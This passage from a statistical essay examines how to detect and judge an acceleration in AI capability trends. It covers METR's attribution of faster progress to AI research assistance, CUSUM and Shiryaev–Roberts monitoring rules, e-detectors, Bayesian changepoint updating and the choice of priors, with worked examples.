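METR also judged that AI was responsible for most of the *current* acceleration, perhaps about 80%, and that other factors had probably contributed to the faster pace of late 2025. This causal judgement is separate from the slope estimate. Even a perfect AECI series would not establish it, because faster hiring, a better training method and AI research assistants could all produce the same line. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats the slope and its cause separately and notes that METR's reasons for the causal judgement were redacted. Cotra is a colleague of METR's investigators but did not work on the assessment or see the full version.

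Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR confidently ruled out one rival explanation for the acceleration, faster growth in training computing power. dprkay points out that this may still leave room for a one-off jump. A single model trained with unusually large resources can outperform models released around the same time, even if computing power grows at its usual average rate.

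Cotra's own argument offers a rough check on whether AI could have had so large an effect. Capabilities depend on computing power and on better methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve more than twice as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra takes a factor of 2 to 3. Finding better methods requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. A simple model that gives both equal importance makes the rate of discovery proportional to $\sqrt{LC}$, where $L$ is labour and $C$ is computing power. If $C$ is unchanged, finding methods $k$ times as fast requires $k^2$ times the labour, here 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use them up. Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

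The match only weakly supports METR's judgement. The implied pace of discovery depends on the square root of the reported uplift, so doubling the uplift raises the pace by only 41%, and halving it lowers the pace by only 29%. Quite different reports would therefore also have seemed to fit. People are also poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have since combined METR's two estimates into one number, a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. This figure assumes that AI accounts for 80% of the excess above 1 in a ratio of 1.9. Applying the same 80% to METR's 95% interval gives 1.4 to 2.4, and applying it to the lowest of the alternative analyses gives less than 1.1. Three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026 was below 4% under even their most aggressive model. A result this surprising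 warrants either a large change of view or more doubt about the estimate, depending on how reliable the redacted evidence is.

### Observations that would separate the readings

Some of these readings will be hard to tell apart for a while, even with new AECI scores. Forecasts based on a slope change alone and on a jump with a smaller slope change differ by only 2.6 points in April 2027, little more than the error on one model's score. The gap would grow to 6.2 points by April 2028 if the trend were otherwise unchanged, but something else will probably change the trend before then.

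A second series could show sooner where the jump came from. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) published Anthropic's pretraining loss over time, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. If a larger pretrained model produced the gain at Mythos Preview, the loss should drop below its trend at that model and then resume its old slope. If reinforcement learning produced the gain, the loss should stay near its trend while the AECI departs from its own trend. Neither result would show how much of the research AI had done.

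OpenAI's next models matter as much as Anthropic's for that question. OpenAI's researchers also work with capable AI agents, so if such agents caused Anthropic's acceleration, OpenAI's line should steepen a second time. If Anthropic was only late in adopting a training method, OpenAI's line should keep its slope of the past two years, and Anthropic's should stay near twice its old pace. The Opus models provide another test, because distillation can bring them up to the Mythos line but can't keep them rising faster than it.

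AI assistance should also make the slope rise, since each better model would speed up work on the next. With five models a year and independent 2-point errors, the difference between the slopes of two successive years has a standard error of 3.6 points a year. One more year of data would therefore clearly show a rise from 29 points a year to 40, but not a rise to 33.

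## Detecting a change as the data arrive

A test for a trend break is designed to be run once, on a finished series. People who follow AI progress get a new score every few weeks and want to know each time whether the pace has changed. If they rerun the test after each new score, every run adds another chance of a false alarm.

A 5% test limits the risk of a false alarm to 5% only if it is used once, as *Multivariate methods for monitoring structural change*, a Bank of England paper, points out. If an analyst tests whether the average deviation from a trend is zero, and repeats the test on all the data so far whenever a new score arrives, the risk grows. When nothing ever changes and the errors are independent and normal, the chance of at least one false alarm is 14% after five tests, 25% after 20 and 37% after 100. It rises slowly because successive tests share most of their data. *Monitoring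 Structural Change* (Chu, White and Stinchcombe, 1996) points out that an analyst who repeats a one-shot test indefinitely will report a nonexistent break with probability one. This happens because the sum of $n$ independent errors, divided by $\sqrt{n}$, keeps fluctuating and eventually exceeds any fixed limit.

Monitoring rules therefore come with a different guarantee, usually the *average run length*, the mean time to the first false alarm when nothing has changed. The *detection delay* is the time between a real change and the alarm. A higher threshold lengthens both. False alarms arrive at a roughly constant rate, so a rule with an average run length of 120 releases can raise one much earlier. The chance of a false alarm is about 10% in the first 13 releases and 39% in the first 60.

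### Page's CUSUM and the Shiryaev–Roberts rule

The statistician E. S. Page published the standard monitoring rule, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, in 1954. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe it in a form that works for any two hypotheses:

1. For each new score $x_n$, compute $\ell(x_n)$, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between "changed" and "unchanged".
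2. Add it to a running total $W$.
3. If the total is negative, reset it to zero.
4. Raise the alarm when the total reaches a threshold $b$.

In one line, this is

$$W_n = \max\big(0,\; W_{n-1}+\ell(x_n)\big)$$

The total stays near zero before a change, because $\ell$ is negative on average, and climbs afterward, when $\ell$ is positive on average. The resets discard evidence from before the most likely date of the change, so $W_n$ is always the log-likelihood ratio for a change starting on that date.

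The Shiryaev–Roberts rule adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starting dates instead of keeping the best one:

$$T_n = (1+T_{n-1})\,e^{\ell(x_n)}$$

Weighting those dates by prior probabilities would turn this into a Bayesian calculation.

In this example, the noise is normal with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2 points, and the suspected lasting jump $\mu$ is 3 points. If $x$ is a score's deviation from the old trend, then $\ell(x) = (\mu x-\mu^2/2)/\sigma^2$. The table covers eight invented releases, with the jump after the fourth.

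| Release | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation $x$ | 1 | −2 | 2 | −1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| $\ell(x)$ | −0.4 | −2.6 | 0.4 | −1.9 | 1.1 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| Shiryaev–Roberts | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 4.3 | 35 | 52 | 731 |

A CUSUM threshold of $\ln 120$, or 4.8, and a Shiryaev–Roberts threshold of 120 are each enough to give an average run length of at least 120 releases. Both rules raise the alarm at release 8. The CUSUM threshold is stricter than necessary, because its true average run length here is about 600 by a standard approximation. A threshold of about 3.2 would be enough for 120 and would have detected the jump one release earlier. Analysts who trust their noise model can find such thresholds by simulation.

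Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, too small to see on a chart. The CUSUM detected the shift 60 observations later with a threshold of 2, but raised a false alarm at observation 112 with a threshold of 1.

### The delay after a sudden shift

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed judging a rule by its worst case, meaning the mean delay when both the date of the change and the earlier data are as unfavourable as possible. According to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, the first optimality result for this problem was Lorden's proof that the CUSUM approaches the shortest possible worst-case delay as the average run length grows. George Moustakides later proved that it is exactly optimal by this criterion, as *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) recounts. For a long average run length $\gamma$, the delay is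 approximately

$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln\gamma}{D}, \qquad D = \frac{\mu^2}{2\sigma^2} \text{ for a normal shift}$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average evidence in one observation after the change. For the 3-point jump, $D$ is 1.125 and the delay is about 4.3 releases. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only two releases to the delay, whereas doubling the noise quadruples it. Better measurement therefore shortens the delay far more than a looser threshold does.

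The Shiryaev–Roberts rule does better by other criteria. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) cites earlier work in which the CUSUM detected changes faster at the start of monitoring and Shiryaev–Roberts detected them faster long afterwards. *On Optimality Properties of the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure* (2007) proves that the rule is exactly optimal when the change comes long after monitoring starts and follows many false alarms. A series of AI records is too short for that case to matter much.

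These results assume independent errors, known distributions before and after the change, and a sudden shift to a new constant level. An acceleration violates the last assumption because the scores move further from the old trend with every release.

### The delay after a change of slope

Suppose records arrive at regular intervals and the pace rises just after one of them, adding $d$ points per record to the old gain. The first record after the change lies $d$ points above the old trend on average, the next lies $2d$ above it, and the $k$-th lies $kd$ above it. The expected evidence from the $k$-th record is its squared deviation over twice the noise variance. After $n$ records the total is

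$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{(kd)^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{d^2\,n(n+1)(2n+1)}{12\,\sigma^2} \approx \frac{d^2n^3}{6\sigma^2}$$

Setting this equal to $\ln\gamma$ gives

$$n \approx \left(\frac{6\,\sigma^2\ln\gamma}{d^2}\right)^{1/3}$$

The delay now grows with the cube root of the noise variance, so doubling the standard deviation lengthens it by about 59% instead of quadrupling it. Halving the extra gain also lengthens it by about 59%.

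*Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) gives the general theory. It shows that when false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly the time the expected evidence takes to reach $\ln\gamma$, and that a version of the CUSUM achieves it. A threshold of $\ln\gamma$ again guarantees an average run length of at least $\gamma$. The simple recursion no longer works, because each score depends on the assumed starting date of the change, and a new record can make an earlier starting date the most likely one. The analyst has to recalculate the total for every possible starting date, which is trivial for a few dozen records.

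On Epoch AI's capability index, reasoning models have gained 14 points a year, with a new record about every two months, or 2.33 points per record. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the analyst accepts one false alarm per 120 records, or about 20 years, which sets the threshold at 4.8. Doubling the pace would add 2.33 points to the gain per record, and a 1.4-fold speed-up would add 0.93.

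| Records since the change | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected evidence, doubling | 1.2 | 6.0 | 16.9 | 36.3 | 66.5 |
| Expected evidence, 1.4-fold | 0.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 | 5.8 | 10.6 |

The expected evidence for a doubling passes the threshold at the second record, after four months, and for a 1.4-fold speed-up at the fourth, after eight months. Random noise can make the alarm come earlier or later. After a doubling, the chance of an alarm is about 64% by the second record and 98% by the third. After the smaller speed-up, it is at least 62% by the fourth record and 90% by the fifth. If the noise is 2 points rather than 1.5, both delays grow by one record. A doubling that begins midway between two records takes until the third record to detect, five months after it begins.

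The calculation assumes that the analyst knows how large a speed-up to look for. An analyst who doesn't know can run one rule for each candidate size and average their Shiryaev–Roberts totals. With two sizes, the average is at least half of the larger total, so the evidence has to rise above the old threshold by at most $\ln 2$, or about 0.7. For both speed-ups in the table, the average still crosses the threshold at the same record as before.

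More seriously, a one-off jump can also set off the alarm. If a series has 1.5-point noise and the previous record is exactly on trend, a single score 5.8 points above it, like Claude Mythos Preview's on the AECI, would bring the statistic for a doubling to 6.0.

Epidemiologists face the same problem with more frequent data. *Detection and Estimation of Local Signals* (2020) applied a slope-change detector to daily COVID-19 cases, allowing a 5% or a 1% chance of a false alarm within a year. The detector flagged an increase on 26 February 2020 and dated the change about five days earlier. In a series with one record every two months, five observations would take ten months. According to the paper, when an alarm comes after so few observations, treating the errors as normally distributed can also make false alarms more common than the stated rate.

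### An estimated baseline

The four- and eight-month delays are for an analyst who knows the old trend exactly. In practice the analyst estimates it by fitting a line to a few records, and an error in the slope produces deviations that grow steadily, just as an acceleration does. With 1.5-point noise and a record every two months, the standard error of the estimated slope is 0.7 points a year with 13 records and 1.7 with seven.

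The table shows when the expected evidence passes 4.8 once the calculation allows for this error, and also what happens when the noise persists.

| Old trend and noise | Doubling | 1.4-fold speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Trend known, independent errors | 2 records (4 months) | 4 records (8 months) |
| Trend fitted to 13 records | 3 (6 months) | 6 (12 months) |
| Trend fitted to 7 records | 3 (6 months) | 12 (24 months) |
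| Trend known, half of each error carries over | 2 (4 months) | 5 (10 months) |
| Trend known, errors accumulate as a random walk | 4 (8 months) | 25 (50 months) |

A doubling is large enough to detect against a poor baseline, but a 1.4-fold speed-up is not. With only seven earlier records, the detection delay triples from eight months to two years.

Chu and colleagues designed monitoring rules for regressions whose coefficients the analyst has to estimate. Ghezzi, Rossi and Trapani (2024), in *Fast Online Changepoint Detection*, describe the usual version. The analyst fits a regression to $m$ training observations that contain no break, uses it to predict each new observation, and adds up the prediction errors. After $k$ new observations, the rule raises an alarm if the sum is further from zero than

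$$c\,\sigma\sqrt{m}\left(1+\frac{k}{m}\right)\left(\frac{k}{m+k}\right)^{\eta}$$

The limit widens as monitoring continues, partly because any error in the baseline affects every prediction. The analyst chooses $\eta$, and the critical value $c$ then sets the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm during the monitoring period, typically at 5%. This is much stricter than controlling the average run length, which allows false alarms to recur.

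The stricter guarantee delays detection. Suppose the analyst knows the old slope, estimates only the level from 12 records, and sets $\eta$ to zero, which makes $c$ about 2.24. In the ECI example, the expected sum crosses the limit at the fourth record after a doubling and the sixth after a 1.4-fold speed-up, two records later than the CUSUM in each case. A larger $\eta$ speeds up detection of changes that occur soon after monitoring starts but slows detection of later ones. Ghezzi and colleagues therefore run several weightings at once, raise the alarm when any crosses its limit, and adjust the critical values to control the overall false-alarm rate.

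The theory behind the monitoring method requires explanatory variables that fluctuate around a stable average. A time trend keeps rising, so the method does not apply directly to a regression on dates. Monitoring the gain from one record to the next avoids the trend, but the difference between two scores contains the noise of both.

### Noise that persists

Persistent noise can delay detection even more than a poor baseline. If errors accumulate as a random walk, each record after an acceleration adds the same amount of evidence, $d^2/2\sigma^2$, instead of more than the one before, where $\sigma$ is now the size of the shock per record. The delay is then proportional to the variance instead of its cube root, which is why a 1.4-fold speed-up takes more than four years to detect in the last row of the table. Real AI series probably lie between that row and the one above it.

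An analyst who wrongly assumes that errors are independent will get more false alarms, since a few lucky scores in a row look like an acceleration. The regression method corrects for this by using the long-run variance, which reflects both the size of the errors and the correlations between them. If half of each error carries over to the next record, the long-run variance is three times the ordinary variance and the limits should be 1.7 times as wide. A dozen records are too few to estimate that correction well.

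*E-detectors* reduce the number of assumptions about the noise. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed them from an idea in betting. Suppose a gambler stakes a new dollar at each release, along with all earlier winnings, on a bet that pays if progress has sped up. If nothing has changed and the bets are fair or worse, the gambler's expected wealth $M$ cannot exceed the expected number of dollars staked. For any stopping time $\tau$, therefore,

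$$E[M_\tau]\le E[\tau]$$

If the rule stops when the gambler's wealth reaches 120, then $E[M_\tau]$ is at least 120, so the average run length is at least 120 releases. This proof does not require normal errors, identical distributions or a large sample. The Shiryaev–Roberts rule is a special case in which each bet multiplies the stake by the likelihood ratio.

Shin and colleagues tested an e-detector on the points difference in each game played by the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team. They assumed only that the difference never exceeded 80 points and that its mean was at most −1 before the change. The detector, set to have an average run length of at least 1,000 games, flagged an improvement during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

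A simple e-detector for AI would bet on whether each new record lies above the old trend. If the chance of this is at most one half, a bet that doubles the money when it wins and loses it otherwise makes no profit on average. A new bet of one unit starts with each record, so the total after successive wins is 2, 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126, and six records in a row above the trend raise the alarm. That takes at least 12 months, however fast progress has become, compared with four months for a CUSUM that correctly assumes a doubling and normal noise.

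Even this rule requires the analyst to know how strongly deviations persist. The bet must be fair *given all earlier results*. If deviations persist, a record that follows a high one is more likely than not to be high too, so the analyst would have to adjust the odds to account for this.

### Late scores and missing records

All of these delays are calculated as if each score appeared on the day of release, but METR published its time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview weeks later. Any such lag adds its full length to the delay. Missing scores lengthen the delay less than proportionally, because with independent noise the delay in months grows with the cube root of the gap between records. If a third of the records never received a score, the average gap would rise from two months to three, but the delay would rise by only about 14%.

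Revisions to past scores, such as those that followed METR's change of task suite, can cancel an alarm that has already been raised. The analyst has to recalculate the whole statistic after each revision, and the guarantee on average run length no longer strictly holds.

### A trial on the frontier since October 2025

Epoch AI's records allow a rough trial. The seven record-setting reasoning models from September 2024 to October 2025 followed a trend of 12.7 points a year, with a residual standard deviation of 1.27 points. The next six records, from November 2025 to June 2026, deviated from an extension of that trend by 0.0, 1.2, 0.4, 1.8, 3.2 and 2.4 points. METR estimated a recent 1.4-fold speed-up across all developers, so a CUSUM designed to detect a speed-up of that size is a natural choice.

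With 1.5-point noise, the statistic reaches 4.0 in June 2026, short of the threshold of 4.8. With 1.27-point noise, it reaches 5.7 and raises the alarm. The alarm therefore depends on a 0.23-point difference in a noise estimate based on seven records. Both versions treat the old line as exact. Allowing for its error lowers the statistic to 0.9 with the larger noise figure and 1.3 with the smaller one, so the data are at most about four times as probable under the speed-up as under the old pace.

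The e-detector also falls short of its threshold, reaching 62 of the required 120. The November record was slightly below the line, and the five that followed were above it. These calculations use Epoch's scores from September 2026, so an analyst working in real time would have had slightly different numbers. The public frontier data up to June were compatible with a 1.4-fold acceleration, but they covered too short a period to distinguish it from an unchanged pace. This trial does not contradict METR's larger estimate for Anthropic, which relied on a different index and on unreleased models.

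### The 2025 simulations

Ho and colleagues used artificial data to test how quickly their index could reveal an acceleration. They generated capabilities that rose at a constant rate until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and then 2, 4 or 8 times as fast. Benchmark difficulties kept rising at the old rate. They converted the capabilities and difficulties into benchmark scores, estimated the capabilities from the scores alone, and fitted two line segments with an unknown break date to the frontier. They counted an acceleration as detected when the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one exceeded a threshold.

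When noise was moderate and all models accelerated, this method detected a twofold acceleration within two to three months. Raising the noise from half to four times the baseline level made detection take 4.1 times as long on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only 25% did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, with a fourfold acceleration taking only slightly less time to detect than a twofold or eightfold one.

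The cube-root formula predicts that an eightfold increase in the standard deviation of the noise will lengthen the delay fourfold, which is close to the observed effect. It also predicts that a fourfold speed-up will take about half as long to detect as a doubling, but this did not happen. One possible reason is that a slope fitted to a handful of recent points is so noisy that the ratio often crosses the threshold early, whatever the true speed-up. The false alarms support this explanation. In simulations with no acceleration, the method falsely detected it 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the observation window.

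Even if a method caught every real acceleration, a false-alarm rate of 38% would make an alarm only 2.6 times as likely when progress had accelerated as when it had not. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend their method as a prompt for further investigation, describe it as ad hoc, and suggest borrowing from research on sequential testing. A CUSUM takes about four months to detect a doubling under favourable assumptions, somewhat longer than their method, but its false alarms are about 20 years apart on average.

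Changes are also easier to detect in the simulated data than in real data. A typical simulation had 600 models spread evenly over ten years and 30 benchmarks, with each model taking a random quarter of the benchmarks. The real data set has about as many models and scores per year, but the simulated capabilities all lie close to one trend, with independent normal noise equal to about one month of progress. Real models range far below the frontier. For example, GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored 18 points less than the record holder at the time. The simulations therefore have about five models a month near the frontier, whereas the real index has had one record every two months. Ho and colleagues' printed formula also adds noise only to capabilities before the break. If their program did the same, detection would look faster than it should.

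When applied to real scores, the method gave a slope ratio of 1.95 for the 2024 break. This was below the paper's threshold of 2, so the method did not formally detect the best-documented acceleration in the data, even in hindsight.

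## Bayesian updating on breaks in trend

A CUSUM alarm means that recent scores fit a faster pace much better than the old one. It does not give the probability that the pace has changed, which also depends on how likely a change was beforehand. Bayesian methods combine the data with that initial probability, called the *prior*. For breaks in a trend, the prior is usually a rate, such as one break per hundred releases.

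In a finished series, the calculation covers every possible break date $\tau$:

$$P(\tau\mid\text{data}) \propto P(\tau)\,L(\tau)$$

$P(\tau)$ is the prior probability of a break on date $\tau$. $L(\tau)$ is the probability of the data if the slope changed on that date, averaged over the slopes the analyst considers plausible. "No break" is another possibility, with its own prior and likelihood. Dividing each product $P(\tau)L(\tau)$ by the sum of all the products, including the one for "no break", gives the *posterior*, the probability of each possibility after seeing the data.

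Averaging over possible break dates corrects for the search across dates that inflated the Chow test. Suppose there are 20 equally plausible dates. A break on the best-fitting date makes the data 50 times as probable as no break would, and a break on any of the other 19 makes them just as probable as no break would. The average ratio is (50 + 19)/20, so the evidence for a break on some date is only about 3.5 to one.

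Half the difference in BIC is roughly the natural logarithm of the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probability with a break to its probability without one. Epoch AI's 17 ECI records favour a break by 3.4 BIC points, which gives a ratio of about 5.5. An analyst who gave a break a 10% chance beforehand should now give it 38%, and one who gave it 50% should now give it 85%. If the errors are independent and normal, leaving out the three earliest models raises the ratio to tens of thousands and makes both analysts nearly certain of a break, so the choice to include those models affects the result far more than the prior does.

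### The run-length recursion

An analyst who follows a series as it grows can update the posterior with each new score. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, gave the standard method, which Fearnhead and Liu derived independently, as *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) notes. The method tracks the *run length* $r_t$, the number of scores since the last break, and keeps a probability for every value it could have. When score $x_t$ arrives, each run either continues or ends:

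$$P(r_t=r+1,\;x_{1:t}) = P(r_{t-1}=r,\;x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,(1-H)$$

$$P(r_t=0,\;x_{1:t}) = \sum_r P(r_{t-1}=r,\;x_{1:t-1})\;\pi_t^{(r)}\,H$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is all scores up to the present one, and $\pi_t^{(r)}$ is the predicted probability of the new score given only the last $r$ scores. The *hazard* $H$ is the chance that a run ends at any given step. It equals $1/\lambda$ if breaks come at random, once every $\lambda$ scores on average. Dividing each result by the sum of all the results gives the posterior over run lengths.

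A run length of zero means that the next score will be the first of a new run. With a constant hazard $H$, the posterior probability of a zero run length is $H$ whatever the scores, because no data from the new run exist yet. Evidence for a break builds up only afterwards, as predictions from short runs become more accurate than those from long ones.

Adams and MacKay tried the method on 4,050 measurements from a well, three years of daily stock returns and a century of coal-mining disasters. They set $\lambda$ by hand, at 250 measurements, 250 trading days and 1,000 weeks respectively. A frontier series of two dozen records is much too short to correct for a bad choice of $\lambda$. The method also assumes that the parameters before and after a break are unrelated. For AI progress this wastes information, since a new slope is more likely to be double the old one than fifty times it.

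The hazard does the work that the alarm threshold did in the CUSUM. This is easiest to see if only one change can happen and the analyst knows the levels before and after it. The recursion then reduces to the odds that the change has happened:

$$\text{odds}_n = \frac{\text{odds}_{n-1}+H}{1-H}\;e^{\ell(x_n)}$$

where $\ell(x_n)$ is again the log-likelihood ratio for the new score. Divided by a very small $H$, these odds become the Shiryaev–Roberts total. The next table applies the formula to the eight invented releases that illustrated the CUSUM, in which a 3-point jump followed the fourth release.

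| Release | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation from old trend | −1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Probability of a change, $H$ = 1/120 | 0.3% | 4% | 23% | 31% | 86% |
| Probability of a change, $H$ = 1/20 | 2% | 19% | 66% | 75% | 98% |

An analyst who expects a change every 20 releases finds it more likely than not at release 6, and one who expects a change every 120 releases has to wait until release 8. For small $H$, announcing a change once its probability passes $c$ is almost the same as running Shiryaev–Roberts with a threshold of

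$$\frac{1}{H}\cdot\frac{c}{1-c}$$

With $H$ at 1/120 and $c$ at one half, the threshold is 120, as before. Raising $c$ to 90% multiplies the threshold by nine. But an average run length limits how often false alarms occur, whereas a posterior of 86% means that 14% of alarms with that posterior should be false, if the prior and the noise model are right.

### One high score and three explanations

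Suppose a model lands 5.8 points above the old trend, as Claude Mythos Preview did on the AECI, and that scores scatter around their trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the pace had doubled when the previous model came out two months earlier, the expected excess would be 2.6 points. The score is 2.9 standard deviations above the first prediction and 1.6 above the second, so it is

$$e^{(2.9^2-1.6^2)/2} \approx 18.6$$

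times as probable under a doubled pace. A 10% prior means odds of one to nine. Multiplying by 18.6 gives odds of about two to one, or a 67% probability of a doubling.

The calculation is correct, but it allows only two explanations. A third is a one-off jump of unknown size. Suppose this has a prior of 15%, taken from the prior of the "no change" hypothesis, and the jump's size is normally distributed with mean zero and a standard deviation of 6 points. Under this third hypothesis, the jump and the scatter together give the predicted scores a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

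| Explanation | Prior | Predicted excess | Density at 5.8 | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 75% | 0 ± 2 | 0.003 | 16% |
| Doubled pace | 10% | 2.6 ± 2 | 0.055 | 40% |
| One-off jump | 15% | 0 ± 6.3 | 0.041 | 44% |

The probability of a doubling falls from 67% to 40%, although neither its prior nor the data changed. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the listed hypotheses, so a poor explanation can get a high probability if the only alternative is worse. If jumps can only be upward, which seems more natural for a new class of model, the probability of a doubling drops to just over a quarter. A spread of 20 points instead of 6 would raise it to 52%, because a hypothesis that allows almost any score assigns little probability to the one observed.

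In the first calculation, before the score arrived, the analyst with two hypotheses gave a result of 5.8 or more only a 0.7% chance. When a result is this unlikely under every hypothesis considered, the list of hypotheses is probably incomplete, though underestimated noise could also explain it. With a scatter of 3 points instead of 2, the two-way comparison gives the doubling a probability of 29% rather than 67%.

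The definition of a jump also affects the update on the next score, Opus 4.7's, which is 1.0 point above the old trend. If a jump lifts all later models, this low score is strong evidence against one, and the probability of the doubling rises from 40% to 50%. If the jump affected only Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 should have scored near the old trend, as it did, and the probability of the doubling falls to 31%. Changepoint models can include the second kind of jump as an outlier, a deviant observation that does not end the current run. *Monitoring Deforestation Using Multivariate Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection with Outliers* (2021) extends the run-length recursion to include such outliers.

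The hypotheses being compared should also include measurement problems. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (Lewis, 2026) suggests a shared artefact as a possible explanation for the 2024 acceleration. Leaving out this possibility makes the posterior probability of a real acceleration too high.

### Where the prior comes from

The trend's own history gives the simplest prior. Laplace's rule of succession starts from complete ignorance about the rate of breaks. After $n$ years without one, it puts the chance of $m$ more years without one at

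$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1}$$

METR's original trend had held for about six years, so the prior chance of a break in the next two is 1 − 7/9, or 22%. If half of all breaks are upward, the chance of an acceleration is 11%. Counting in months instead of years barely changes the result, but counting 2024 as a break raises the 22% to 38%, because the record then has one break in seven years.

At one record every two months, an 11% chance over two years is about 1% per record. This is close to the rate of one in 120 used above and much lower than the 10% in the worked example. With a 1% prior, the probability of a doubling in the two-way comparison would be 16% instead of 67%. An analyst who starts from 10% needs another reason to expect a break at that particular moment.

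The history of past technologies could supply a prior probability of acceleration. If a group of comparable technologies had shown four lasting accelerations in 200 years of combined history, the rate would be 2% a year. But technologies often become famous because they took off, so a list drawn from memory will contain too many accelerations.

Theories about what drives progress can justify a higher prior, and they also predict the shape of the change. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's revised task suite, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It attributed the faster growth to companies using a larger share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, and predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once that share was already large. This adds a temporary speed-up to the list of hypotheses. Theories of automated research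 instead predict a slope that keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work, but they can still assign a low probability to acceleration by a particular date. Lifland and colleagues' most aggressive model gave a probability of at most 4% to a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. With a prior of 4%, the evidence would have to be more than 24 times as probable with such an acceleration as without it to make the acceleration more likely than not.

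Disagreements of this size about the prior matter a lot for what people should believe today, but less for when they will come to agree. If the slope changes and errors are independent, the detection delay grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the threshold. Lowering the prior from 1 in 120 to 1 in 1,200 then lengthens the delay by only about 14%. If the noise accumulates like a random walk, the same reduction in the prior lengthens the delay by about 50%.

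### The argument over Claude Opus 4.5

METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval reaching up to 20 hours 25 minutes, and forum commenters argued about how far to update on it. One commenter thought people were updating too much and compared the result with other tests. Using the improvement from Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 as the expected pace for the larger Opus models, the commenter calculated that Opus 4.5 was 4.5 months ahead of schedule on the 50% horizon, only 1.3 months ahead on the ECI, and on schedule on a coding benchmark. The commenter concluded that the true horizon was probably between 3 hours 10 minutes and 3 hours 30 minutes. In a similar discussion of METR's error bars, others replied that even an imprecise measurement was worth having because most people's uncertainty about AI progress already covered more than a factor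 of ten.

Much of this disagreement is about the prior. On a logarithmic scale, the updated estimate is an average of the prior guess and the measurement, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. METR's interval implies an error of about a factor of 1.9. Someone who expected 200 minutes should have updated to about 220 if their uncertainty was a factor of 1.4, or to about 255 if it was a factor of 2.5.

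The check has two weaknesses. It assumes that Opus improves at the same rate as Sonnet, which nearly rules out in advance that Opus had sped up. It also counts METR's 80% horizon, which was a month behind schedule, as separate evidence, although METR warns that the 80% and 50% horizons are not fully independent because both come from the same two-parameter curve. Even the later interval from METR's revised task suite, which starts at 170 minutes, does not exclude the sceptical figure.

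Cotra's forecast for 2026 illustrates why a single horizon measurement gives little information about the slope of a trend. In January, the long-run trend implied a frontier horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because the recent trend might be faster. A 131-day doubling time would have implied about 42 hours, so on a logarithmic scale she had moved a little over a quarter of the way towards the faster trend. For Opus 4.6's release date, the slow trend predicted 6.4 hours and the fast trend 7.4. METR's estimate of about 12 hours was so imprecise that it was only 1.2 times as probable under the fast trend. If Cotra's partial move is treated as a 28% probability that the fast trend was correct, METR's estimate should have raised that probability to about 32%. Because the score was surprisingly high under both trends, it justified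 raising the estimate of current ability but gave little reason to change the growth rate.

Disappointing scores can lead to the same mistake in reverse. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reply to tdko (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, called this strong evidence against the superexponential curve in *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI development. That curve reached four hours by the end of 2025, so the score did count heavily against it. It was much weaker evidence against gentler superexponential curves, whose predictions for that month were close to those of an exponential. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, updated more moderately. He had seen reasons to expect very fast progress, perhaps a 50% horizon of eight hours by then, and GPT-5 reached just over two. But horizons were doubling every 135 days that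 year, compared with 210 historically, so he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than before.

### Sharing information across laboratories and tasks

A prior can also come from the rest of the data. A *hierarchical model* treats the slopes of different laboratories as draws from a common distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\omega$, and estimates that distribution along with the slopes. If laboratory $j$'s own data give a slope $\hat b_j$ with standard error $s_j$, its final estimate is

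$$w_j\,\hat b_j + (1-w_j)\,\mu, \qquad w_j = \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2+s_j^2}$$

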